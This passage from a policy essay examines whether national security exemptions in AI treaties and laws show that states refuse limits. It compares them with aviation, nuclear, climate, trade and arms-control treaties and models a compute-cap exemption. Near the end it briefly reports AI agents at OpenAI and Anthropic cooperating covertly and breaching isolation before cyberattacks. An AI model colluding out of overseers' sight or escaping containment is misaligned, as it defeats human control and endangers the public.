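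The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable point about who should set the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Unlike Anthropic, elected governments answer to voters for how they fight. This justifies buying from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer said at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), but it does not justify trying to cut the company off from every defence contractor.

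The dispute is weaker evidence for the self-exemption argument than it looks. The Pentagon demanded freedom to do whatever the law allows, and a statute or a treaty in force would change what the law allows. An official could consistently reject Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare and obey the same ban from Congress. The dispute also concerned only the use of a finished model, and neither side proposed a limit on what the Pentagon may build. It does suggest that suppliers' restrictions cannot replace public rules, because even if the Pentagon had accepted both restrictions, Anthropic could not have seen whether anyone was breaking them.

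### The commitments compared

In the table, an outside check means one by somebody beyond the government or ministry whose AI is in question.

| Measure | Binding? | Covers development? | Outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons reviews under Article 36 | Yes, on parties | Yes, for weapons | No |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes | No |
| REAIM document (2026) | No | In part, through testing and risk assessment | No |
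| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | No | Only a general call for prudence | No |
| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons (2019) | No | Yes, for weapons | No |
| Paris Call (2026) | No | No specific rule for military AI | Testing "where appropriate" |
| US national security memorandum (2024) | On agencies, but now of uncertain standing | Little; mostly use | No |
| Pentagon directive 3000.09 | Within the department | Yes, for weapons | Reports to Congress |
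| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, but not on AI solely for defence or security | Not for exempt AI | Not for exempt AI |
| Anthropic's contract terms | By contract, until the Pentagon rejected them | No | No |

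## How treaties on other technologies treat military activity

Governments exempted their armed forces from civil treaties long before they wrote any rules for AI. For several technologies, the same governments also negotiated arms control, so these cases can be used to test the self-exemption argument. If wanting a military exemption in a civil treaty meant that a state was unwilling to accept limits in general, the states that wanted one should also have refused arms control on the same technology.

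### Civil treaties that leave out the armed forces

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, is the basis of the rules for flights between countries. Under Article 3, it applies "only to civil aircraft" and excludes state aircraft, which include those "used in military, customs and police services". As in the EU's AI Act, the exemption depends on use rather than on the maker, so an ordinary airliner can become a state aircraft when an air force uses it to move troops. The *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* from ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, records a complaint by the international pilots' federation that governments did not apply Article 3 uniformly.

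The exemption is partial. A state aircraft needs permission to fly over another country, and governments must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their own state aircraft. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, states added Article 3 bis, which bars them from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In May 2025 ICAO's council found that Russia had failed in its duties when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice. The treaty now restricts military action against civil aircraft, but it still does not regulate how air forces build or maintain their own planes.

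The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) came eight years after the Chernobyl accident. Its parties must license their plants, keep the regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy, assess safety throughout a plant's life and let other governments review their reports. But Article 2 limits these duties to any "land-based civil nuclear power plant". This excludes submarine reactors, reactors that make plutonium for bombs and civilian research reactors.

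This treaty comes closest of the civil treaties to the problem of loss of control, because the danger from a reactor does not depend on who owns it. The preamble mentions that accidents can have effects across borders, which is equally true of a radiation leak at a naval base.

Other treaties fill only part of the gap. The preamble to a 1997 convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste recognises that states should manage excluded military waste in line with the convention's objectives (reprinted in the Dutch official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1999). *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* also recognises the importance of guarding material used for military purposes, but only in its preamble, which creates no duty. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident goes further, obliging states to warn others of accidents that could spread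 dangerous radiation abroad. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including those on warships. States may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Governments that would not open their military reactors to peer review had therefore already agreed to report serious accidents in them.

National rules can also help. Australia, which plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines, established a naval nuclear safety regulator in 2025 (Australian Embassy, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026), but the regulator is accountable only to Australia.

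The third civil example is the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. It exempted only some military emissions, despite its reputation for exempting armed forces entirely. In a decision published with the protocol by the UN's climate convention, UNFCCC (1997), governments excluded two relevant kinds of emissions from national totals: those from fuel sold for international sea and air transport, and those from multilateral operations under the UN Charter. Countries still had to report both separately. Emissions from other operations counted, so fuel that an army burned on exercises at home used up part of its country's allowance.

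American negotiators secured the wording on multilateral operations at the end of an all-night session on the last night of the talks, according to The War Horse's *US Military Has a Pollution Problem but No Accountability*. The United States never ratified the protocol, even though other governments had conceded the wording it asked for.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 removed the automatic exemption for military emissions but does not oblige any country to cut them, as Grist's *U.S. military no longer automatically exempt from emissions targets under Paris deal* explains. Reporting them is voluntary in practice. The Conflict and Environment Observatory, a British research group, notes that the reporting guidelines cover only military fuel (CEOBS). This leaves out the supply chains that produce most military emissions.

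No other body has filled this gap. The Kyoto Protocol left emissions from fuel used in international flights and shipping to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization, according to UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport*. But ICAO's founding treaty does not apply to military aircraft, and the main treaty on pollution from ships does not apply to warships.

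### Exceptions with conditions attached

By contrast, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that is now part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO), covers security measures but excuses them under certain conditions. Article XXI(b) lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action relates to nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

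No WTO panel had interpreted Article XXI before 2019, according to the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), a teaching text. That year a panel did so in a case about goods travelling from Ukraine through Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. In 2016 Russia had required this traffic to go through Belarus and banned some goods altogether. When Ukraine complained, Russia replied that Article XXI was self-judging and that the panel had no power to examine the matter. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not review Russia's claim.

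The WTO panel disagreed. It reasoned that the listed circumstances exist to limit a government's discretion, and that they would limit nothing if the same government decided whether they were present. In its view, outsiders can establish whether a war or an international emergency exists, and an ordinary political or economic quarrel does not qualify.

The panel found support in the records of 1947, which count against the later American position. The American delegation had considered and rejected a War Department proposal to let each state interpret the exception for itself. One of its negotiators told the other governments that an exception for security interests without further limits "would permit anything under the sun". The same negotiator also said that nobody could call an action under the exception a violation, which gives the American view some support, but added that a state harmed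 by the action could still seek redress.

Russia nevertheless won the case. Its relations with Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014, and the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict. The panel required little else. A state must define its essential security interests in good faith and describe them well enough to show that they are real. The further the situation is from war, the more detail it must give. Its measures must also be a plausible way to protect those interests, but the state alone decides whether they are necessary. Russia had barely described its interests, and had set out the emergency partly as a "hypothetical question" to avoid disclosing information, but the panel found this "minimally satisfactory" so close to an armed conflict. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* says it is unusual for a WTO panel to find no breach at all.

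This kind of review would catch a government that cited national security to protect its shoe industry in peacetime, but rarely one that exaggerated a real danger. It also depends on governments accepting the result. In December 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency. The United States refused to change the tariffs and appealed to a body that could not hear the case, because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges for years.

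The GATT still gives an injured state more recourse than the Council of Europe's AI convention does. Article 3(2) of the convention lists no circumstances that a panel could check, and the convention doesn't set up a panel to hear disputes.

Nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, use procedural rules to limit an exemption. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for the material in their peaceful activities. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear-armed made no such promise and accept inspections only voluntarily. This is a very large exemption that the five states gave themselves, and almost every other country agreed to it.

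The treaty does not forbid the other states every military use of nuclear material, only explosives. A navy may run its submarines on enriched uranium. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, deals with this case:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the planned use. It must make clear that the use does not break any promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into nuclear weapons or other explosives.
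2. The two sides agree on an arrangement that sets out, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material.
3. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA must agree to the timing, procedures and reporting, but it does not approve the military activity or see classified information about it. The state is therefore exempt from inspection for a time but still bound by the ban on nuclear weapons. By contrast, a laboratory covered by the defence exclusion in the AI convention is exempt from both the convention's duties and any check on compliance with them.

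It is still unknown whether paragraph 14 works. Australia and Brazil have invoked it for nuclear-powered submarines, and South Korea announced plans in late 2025 to build them too. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, calls the paragraph a loophole and expects the three programmes to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it weapons-grade, outside IAEA inspection. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium enough for a bomb.

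China has also objected. A Chinese paper circulated by the IAEA in 2025 calls the Australian programme "unique and unprecedented", because Britain and the United States would give weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons. Australia replies that the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty foresaw naval propulsion and that the paragraph provides for it (Australian Embassy, Vienna). It has also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and the reactors will arrive as sealed units that never need refuelling. In June 2026 Australia was still negotiating its arrangement, which will go to the IAEA's board for "appropriate action". Rauf complains that after more than four years the agency's member states still know little about the technical details.

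### Treaties aimed at military programmes

A third group of treaties covers states' own weapons work, so exempting the military would have left almost nothing to cover.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It covers peaceful explosions as well as weapons tests because the two were hard to tell apart. It allows underground explosions if the radioactive debris stays within the borders of the state that sets them off. The treaty has no exception for defensive purposes. It does not provide for inspections, and each government monitors the others with its own instruments.

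The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 goes further. Its parties promise never "to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up weapons designed to deliver such agents. An army may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine or a gas mask, but it could not justify keeping a tonne. The same rule applies to soldiers and civilians, so a military laboratory must be able to justify what it holds.

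The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It required their owners to destroy them, and inspectors check compliance. The treaty permits toxic chemicals for industry, medicine and research, for protection against chemical weapons, and for police work such as riot control. It also permits military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as toxic rocket fuel. Even for permitted purposes, a state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents.

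All three treaties accommodate national security in their withdrawal rules. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and that decision is left to the party alone. It must give about three months' notice and, under the two later treaties, explain its reasons to the UN Security Council. A state that withdraws loses the treaty's benefits, and its rivals know that it has left. By contrast, a state that relies on Article 3(2) of the AI convention remains a party in good standing and need not tell anyone.

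### Civil regulation and arms control on the same technology

Several states have exempted their armed forces from civil rules on a technology and accepted arms control on it as well.

| Technology | Civil rules and the military | Arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Chicago Convention (1944): does not apply to military aircraft | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990): capped combat aircraft at 6,800 for each of the two blocs |
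| Nuclear technology | Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994): covers only civil power plants | Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) and later limits on missiles and warheads |
| Chemicals | EU chemicals law (2006): lets member states exempt substances for defence | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993): bans a class of weapons |

States have exempted military activity from some treaties while accepting limits on it in others. When governments left military reactors out of the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, the United States and Russia had been accepting limits on their nuclear forces for three decades. In April 1997 the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened its military sites to foreign inspectors. That December its negotiators in Kyoto insisted on special treatment for the emissions of military operations. Its position in Kyoto was therefore a poor guide to the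 military limits it would accept elsewhere.

A civil safety treaty gives a government common standards and smoother trade, but its air force gains little from letting civil inspectors into its hangars. An arms control treaty restrains the government's rivals. Even adversaries can both gain from such an agreement, because one side's loss is not always the other's gain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes this idea, which goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. A defence ministry can therefore reject a civil safety treaty and want an arms control treaty without contradicting itself.

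A military exemption in a civil treaty is poor evidence of whether states would accept arms control. States that exempt an activity from a civil treaty may still agree to limit it in an arms control treaty, but many exempt activities, such as military emissions, have never had one. There is also no treaty limiting how many armed drones a country may build.

### Did states give up only what they did not need?

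Governments probably banned biological and chemical weapons partly because they had little use for them. Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention banning them, partly because his advisers considered them unreliable and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Chemical weapons are cumbersome to use against troops with masks and protective suits.

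The Soviet Union evidently valued biological weapons. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a vast secret weapons programme, which Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who could have discovered the programme. So a state may accept a ban on a weapon it wants, but its signature alone does not show that it will comply.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of states' willingness to bind themselves, since no state with a large arsenal thought them useless. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty constrained the superpowers little, because they could continue testing underground, and the United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after signing it. The treaty did stop them from spreading fallout over their own citizens and other countries. France and China, which were behind in developing nuclear weapons and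 still wanted to test in the atmosphere, refused to join.

Later agreements restricted the weapons themselves. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to a few fixed defensive sites and forbade them to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The ban covered some technology that neither side had yet built. In 1985, the Reagan administration reinterpreted the text to allow more testing of space-based defences, and Congress resisted. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States used the withdrawal clause. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of modern missiles, almost 2,700 in all, and lasted until 2019. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

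These agreements partly answer the objection. States did limit weapons they valued highly, but mostly when each could match the other. Fujimoto and Benz write that the United States first tried to preserve its nuclear lead, and that arms control began only after that lead had largely disappeared and the race had made both sides less secure. A government that believes it is winning has less reason to stop. This is a difficulty for any limit on AI development, whether or not AI laws contain national security exemptions.

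The nuclear agreements also depended on checks that both sides trusted. Inspectors under the INF Treaty measured the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. A limit on training compute would not need such a test, since it restricts only the amount of computing, but each side would still have to be able to measure how much the other's military uses.

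## Do the exemptions show that states are unwilling to be bound?

Governments have often exempted their armed forces from a civil treaty and then accepted arms control on the same technology. The exemptions in AI rules could still be informative about states' willingness to be bound, because governments wrote them recently, specifically for AI, and with narrower wording available. Whether they are depends on the three middle premises of the self-exemption argument: that states chose the exemptions freely, that the exemptions cover development as well as use, and that the choice reveals an unwillingness to be bound.

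### Was the choice free?

The best evidence that states chose freely is that the exemption grew between the early drafts and the final text in all three negotiations, and that in Europe it grew while critics publicly asked for a narrower one.

A text that dozens of governments agree on is a poor guide to what any one of them wants. Helfer notes in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that negotiators tend to settle on "lowest common denominator" provisions that suit the most reluctant participants. If one influential government insists on an exemption and forty others do not care enough to fight it, the exemption applies to all of them. Iceland, for example, has no standing army but signed the AI convention with its defence exclusion.

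The convention's national security exemption is optional, so a party can still decline to use it. Babická and Giacomin urge governments to apply the treaty as far as possible to defence and research too. If a government did so, that would be clear evidence against the self-exemption argument, but the convention had only one ratification by October 2026, so hardly any government has had to decide.

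The premise therefore holds for governments as a group, at least for the two European security exemptions and the limit on the UN panel. It is weaker for the Council of Europe's defence exclusion, because the organisation's Statute left governments less choice. It also does not show what each state preferred.

### Does it matter that the exemptions cover development?

A state may develop a security system without being bound by the convention or the AI Act, so the third premise is accurate. Babická and Giacomin point out that the original version of the convention expressly covered design and development, which makes the final text look like a retreat.

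But the convention also leaves out most civilian research, and the AI Act does not cover a defence ministry's training run mainly because the ministry is not selling anything. The premise is true, but it gives the argument little support because it does not show that states singled out their own development for exemption.

### Other reasons to write an exemption

The fourth premise, about motive, is the hardest to establish because states could have included the same clause for several other reasons. Each of those reasons should have left evidence elsewhere.

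If negotiators exempted security AI because their organisation had no power over it, the exemptions should cover only what lies outside its powers. The Council of Europe's defence exclusion fits this explanation well, since the drafters took its wording from the organisation's Statute. The optional security exemption does not fit, because the Council's own court, the European Court of Human Rights, has ruled on security measures for decades. The AI Act fits partly, because the EU treaties reserve national security to the member states, but governments also exempted private contractors, which arguably goes further than the treaties require. Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, adds that the European Defence Fund shows member states can cooperate on defence when they want to. The UN General Assembly has no such limit on its powers and passes resolutions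 on both civilian and military AI.

The limits on these organisations' competence are arguably an older form of self-exemption, since states set those limits themselves. But governments wrote the Council of Europe's Statute in 1949, and their views on armies then are not evidence about AI.

A second possibility is that governments left military AI to another forum. If so, they should be pressing for rules there, and many are. Austria, Belgium and Ireland, which are all covered by the AI Act's military exemption, were among the seven governments that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons in November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). In October 2026, 171 states backed a third resolution on military AI in the General Assembly's First Committee, this one providing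 for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, according to Nguyen's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The explanation fails for the United States and Israel, which both signed the AI convention, with its exclusion of defence, and then opposed binding rules in the forum that deals with weapons.

Governments also defended the exemptions by pointing to existing law. EU states do remain answerable under the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights if their national security AI violates those treaties, as Plixavra Vogiatzoglou notes in Verfassungsblog. But existing law also covers tax offices and town councils, and the negotiators still gave those bodies new duties, so it cannot explain why they treated intelligence services differently.

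Secrecy justifies some exemption for security work, but a much narrower one than governments wrote. An intelligence service cannot tell a suspect that an AI system has flagged his messages, or publish the details of the system. But if secrecy were the only reason for the exemptions, governments would have lifted only the duties to disclose information and kept those a service can carry out in secret, such as testing a system and assessing its risks. The AI Act already takes a similar approach with police forces, which register high-risk systems in a section of the EU's database that the public cannot see. Nuclear inspectors have a comparable arrangement for submarine fuel.

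The exemption may also have been included to attract more members. If so, some government should have demanded it as a condition of joining and then joined. The convention's loose rules on private companies fit this pattern. The United States, Britain, Japan and Israel reportedly wanted companies left out, the negotiators gave each party a choice, and all four signed. There is no similar evidence for the security exemption. Only the European Commission is known to have lobbied for one, and the EU's member states were already taking part in the negotiations. The explanation does not fit the AI Act, because an EU regulation binds every member state once it passes.

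Lastly, states may have wanted freedom to compete. This explanation is closest to the self-exemption argument. If it were right, the states with the most advanced military AI should resist most, and they did in the talks on autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) described the reluctant states as those that have the technology. Csernatoni describes a contest in which China plans for "intelligentized warfare" and the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. The European exemptions fit this explanation less well. China and Russia had no part in writing them, and Andorra and San Marino, which are not in any AI race, signed the same convention.

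The clauses have different explanations. The Council of Europe's limited powers explain its defence exclusion, and a division of labour between forums largely explains the UN's. The Council of Europe's security exemption is the hardest to excuse. The European Commission wanted the treaty to match the AI Act, which explains why there was such an exemption but not why it became so broad.

### Do exemptions make commitments possible?

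Scholars of treaty design take a more favourable view, that an exemption allows a state to commit itself. Helfer compares flexible clauses to insurance. A government that does not know how burdensome a treaty will be in ten years is more likely to join, and to accept demanding duties, if it has some way out. The tools Helfer lists include reservations, withdrawal and "self-judging exclusions".

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) presents a mathematical model of escape clauses, which let a state temporarily suspend its duties without breaking the agreement. Two governments first bargain over the penalty for using the clause. They then set trade barriers over many rounds, and each gains by cheating, but both lose if both cheat. In any round, an unexpected political shock may put a government under heavy pressure to protect an industry.

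If the penalty for using the clause is too high, a government under pressure breaks the agreement outright. If it is too low, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. With a moderate penalty, a government can use the clause in a bad year, accept the penalty, and return to cooperation. The two sides also find it easier to reach an agreement, because neither is permanently bound to terms that turn out badly.

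The exemptions in the AI texts fail this test. A government that uses the convention's security exemption faces no penalty, need not tell anyone and never has to resume compliance. Real escape clauses tend to have more safeguards. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law*, finds that states draft these clauses in detail, specifying for example whether a state needs approval to use one, so that nobody can exploit them to undo the bargain. Her opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that the average agreement has a withdrawal provision but no escape clause.

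The convention also lets a party withdraw at about three months' notice, so governments that only wanted a way out if the treaty later became unwelcome already had one without the exemption. A defender could answer that the exemption limits the treaty's subject, which allowed governments to accept firm duties for everything else. This defense is less persuasive because most of those duties restate existing obligations.

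Critics of loose clauses argue that they deprive a treaty of its effect. Pelc's *Making and bending international rules*, a study of exceptions in trade law, treats preventing abuse as the central problem of flexibility. According to Helfer, states willing to cooperate also invest less in a treaty if they expect others to escape their obligations. This problem is fairly small in a human rights treaty, because Norwegians benefit when Norway complies, whatever Japan does. It would be much larger in arms control, where each side's restraint depends on the other's.

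Using an exemption may also be a sign that a state takes the rules seriously. Helfer summarises two studies of emergency derogations from human rights treaties. One found that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to derogate, and that they usually announced which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments with weak courts have less need to derogate, since nobody is likely to hold them to the treaty. The other study found that autocracies violated more rights during declared emergencies, but democracies did not. A government may ask for an exemption because it expects to have to obey the rules, while one that plans to ignore a treaty can sign it without an exemption.

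### A worked example

An exemption is weak evidence that a state is unwilling to be bound if willing states would write one almost as often. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose 100 states are unwilling to accept limits on their own AI and 100 are willing. If 95% of the unwilling states would put a national security exemption in a civil AI law, and 80% of the willing ones would do so for one of the other reasons, then 95 unwilling and 80 willing states would write one. Seeing the exemption would therefore raise the probability that a state is unwilling only from 50% to about 54% (95 of 175).

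The result depends most on the assumption that 80% of willing states would write such a clause. If the figure were only 40%, the result would be about 70%. But a high figure is reasonable, because governments exempt security work from many civil rules. Vogiatzoglou notes that the EU's general data protection law and its separate law on police data both exclude national security activities, though neither is an AI law. Aviation and nuclear safety treaties also have military exclusions.

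Other evidence could be stronger. The table starts from even odds each time, and its figures are again illustrative.

| Evidence | Share of unwilling states | Share of willing states | Probability that the state is unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an exemption into a civil AI text | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Rejects narrower wording for it | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| Votes against a non-binding resolution on military AI | 30% | 10% | 75% |
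| Does not vote against the resolution | 70% | 90% | 44% |

The breadth of an exemption is better evidence of unwillingness to be bound than its existence. A government worried only about its organisation's powers, or only about secrecy, had no need to remove the word "essential" from the convention. This is the best argument for the fourth premise, but it is limited because the drafting group worked in secret and nobody outside it knows which governments wanted the change.

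### What votes add

One advantage of using votes as evidence is that each is cast by a single government. A state willing to accept limits also has little reason to vote against a resolution that creates no legal duties. Only five states opposed the 2025 resolution on military AI. If an unwilling state is three times as likely to oppose it as a willing one, as in the table, a vote against it raises the probability that a state is unwilling from 50% to 75%.

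A vote in favour is much weaker evidence of willingness, because an unwilling state can cast one without giving anything up. China has not opposed the military resolutions, which is mildly encouraging but does not show that it would accept an inspection.

Even a vote against a resolution may not show that a state is unwilling to be bound. Burundi opposed the 2025 resolution, but it is unlikely to have been protecting a lead in military AI. The American vote reversed the previous administration's policy and, like the later vote against the members of the UN's civilian AI panel, fits a general objection to the UN governing AI. Objections to Iran can also affect American votes at the UN. According to EconoTimes, the United States refused to support a draft on sand and dust storms in November 2026 because the text referred to meetings in Tehran.

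The talks on autonomous weapons that month were a better test, because the proposal was to negotiate binding rules on military AI. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the two countries weakened the text. A clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two on Saturday morning the majority offered to negotiate an "instrument" without settling whether it would be binding. Russia still objected, reportedly to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by 3:30. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

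Refusing even to begin negotiating a limit is much stronger evidence of a government's unwillingness to be bound than accepting a standard exclusion in a human rights treaty. In the same talks, most states asked for binding limits on military AI, which counts against the self-exemption argument in their case, although many of them have few AI weapons to give up.

### Why three texts are not three pieces of evidence

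The self-exemption argument gets much of its strength from repetition, since the Council of Europe, the EU and the UN all left out military AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each exemption had a 95% chance of appearing if states were unwilling to be bound and an 80% chance if they were willing. If the three decisions were independent, together they would raise the probability that states are unwilling from 50% to about 63%. If two of them copied the first, the probability would rise only to about 54%, the same as with one exemption.

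Something close to copying explains the exemptions in the Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU's AI Act. The 27 EU member states made up more than half of the 46 Council of Europe members negotiating the convention, and they were working on the AI Act over the same period. The Commission reportedly lobbied to align the convention with the Act, whose exemption closely follows the one that governments had drafted for the ePrivacy Regulation. Both exemptions therefore owe much to a single dispute with the EU's highest court, which began before either AI text existed.

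The UN resolutions had different authors but borrowed from each other. The phrase "non-military domain" passed from an American resolution to a Chinese one, then to the Global Digital Compact and the mandate of the Scientific Panel.

Votes also aren't always independent evidence. In 2025 the United States opposed resolutions on military AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear command. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that it is unwilling to be bound, and each vote is three times as likely from an unwilling state as from a willing one. Three independent votes would raise that probability to 96%. But one administration cast all three under one policy, so a figure not far above 75%, the result for a single vote, is more sensible.

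### Unwilling to accept what?

"Unwilling to be bound" can mean that a state rejects a particular treaty or law, that it rejects all of them, or that it will not accept limits unless its rivals do. The self-exemption argument holds only if states are unwilling in at least the third sense, but its proponents usually treat the exemptions as proof that states reject every treaty or law.

The exemptions show little more than that governments, as a group, did not want these particular rules to bind their security work. A government can object to a complaints procedure for people its spies have watched, or to EU judges reviewing its contracts, without objecting to a limit on how powerful a model anyone may train.

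The claim that states would reject every text is false for most of them, at least on autonomous weapons. It is more plausible for Russia, given its conduct in Geneva, and for the United States under President Trump, whose government has promised to reject all UN efforts to control AI. But the United States has said it would discuss military AI with other countries outside the UN, and the Pentagon restricts its own development of autonomous weapons, so the evidence does not show that it refuses all limits. This evidence also comes from votes and negotiations rather than from the exemptions, which do not by themselves support the fourth premise.

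There has been almost no test of whether states would accept limits on AI if their rivals did. The AI Act could not bind the Chinese or American armed forces, so a European government that put its own army under the Act would have received nothing from them in return. The convention would not have protected an army any better, because a rival's complaints procedure does not make anyone safer from that rival's weapons. Even a state that wanted a mutual limit on military AI, and would accept nothing less, would therefore have accepted both exemptions.

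The negotiators were also focused on other issues, mainly human rights in the Council of Europe, product safety in Brussels, and development in the General Assembly. Loss of control was a minor topic that came up mostly in the AI Act's late additions on general-purpose models. Governments were not asked in any of the three negotiations whether they would stop a dangerous training run of their own if every other government had to do the same.

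## What an exemption would do to a limit on loss of control

Governments that accepted a cap on training compute might insist on a national security exemption. That could be nearly as bad as refusing the cap, because an exemption would weaken the cap far more than it weakens a human rights treaty.

Suppose that the United States, China and most other countries agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The figure is illustrative, and is a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence described earlier. Suppose also that the negotiators copy an existing clause that exempts AI developed or used for national security or defence by any type of entity.

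### The danger does not depend on the owner

A cap on training makes sense only if nobody knows how to build more capable models safely. If companies do not know how, an air force using the same methods does not either.

Military laboratories have some advantages. They vet their staff and can keep a model on a network disconnected from the internet, which makes it harder for anyone to steal the model or for the model to reach the outside world. But isolation can fail, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, which Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. An army is also more likely to train a model for cyberattacks or connect it to weapons, and fewer outside researchers could examine it for signs of trouble.

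The exemption would also let a defence ministry exceed the cap by any amount. Exceeding it only slightly might do no harm, if the negotiators had set it well below the level they thought dangerous. Exempting a joint international laboratory instead of national ones would raise the same problem, because an international team would not know how to control the model either.

### Who could carry on training

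Under a national security exemption, state programmes could continue as before. Many companies could too, because the exemption depends on the purpose of the work, not on who does it. A company barred from training a larger model for its customers could train one for a defence ministry with the same staff and data centre. The ministry would have a good reason to offer the contract, because the work would keep the country's AI industry at the frontier while foreign companies without such contracts had to stop.

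A narrower clause, limited to models "exclusively" for security purposes, would stop the company from selling the finished model to the public, but the model would already have been trained. The company could also use the exempt model's answers to train a smaller model that stays under the cap, and sell that one.

An invented example shows how much the contractors matter. Suppose that without an agreement, 20 projects would exceed the cap, four run by governments and 16 by companies, and that each has an independent 5% chance of causing a serious loss of control. The chance of at least one serious loss of control is then about 64%. If the agreement stops all 16 companies, the chance falls to about 19%. If 12 of the companies continue as defence contractors, it falls only to about 56%.

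Real projects would not carry equal or independent risks, and the government projects might well be the most dangerous. Still, a cap that exempts only governments' own laboratories could be much better than no cap. It might achieve very little if it also exempted contractors, and governments would probably insist on that exemption because most security agencies depend on industry for advanced AI.

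### Chips that inspectors cannot count

Inspectors would probably check compliance by tracking advanced chips. If they know that a country has a million of them but find only 800,000 in the data centres they visit, somebody may be using the missing 200,000 to train a model in secret. Under the exemption, the government can answer that the missing chips are at defence sites, which inspectors may not enter. That may be true, but inspectors cannot tell whether the chips there are being used to plan supply convoys or to train a model far above the cap.

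Monitoring a few well-known AI companies would not solve this problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why governments would want to keep the sites closed. Nuclear technology has a few visible facilities, but military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so checking a limit would require intrusive access to military and economic secrets. They conclude that traditional arms control does not suit AI. If they are right, even governments that sincerely want the cap to work will have strong reasons to seek an exemption.

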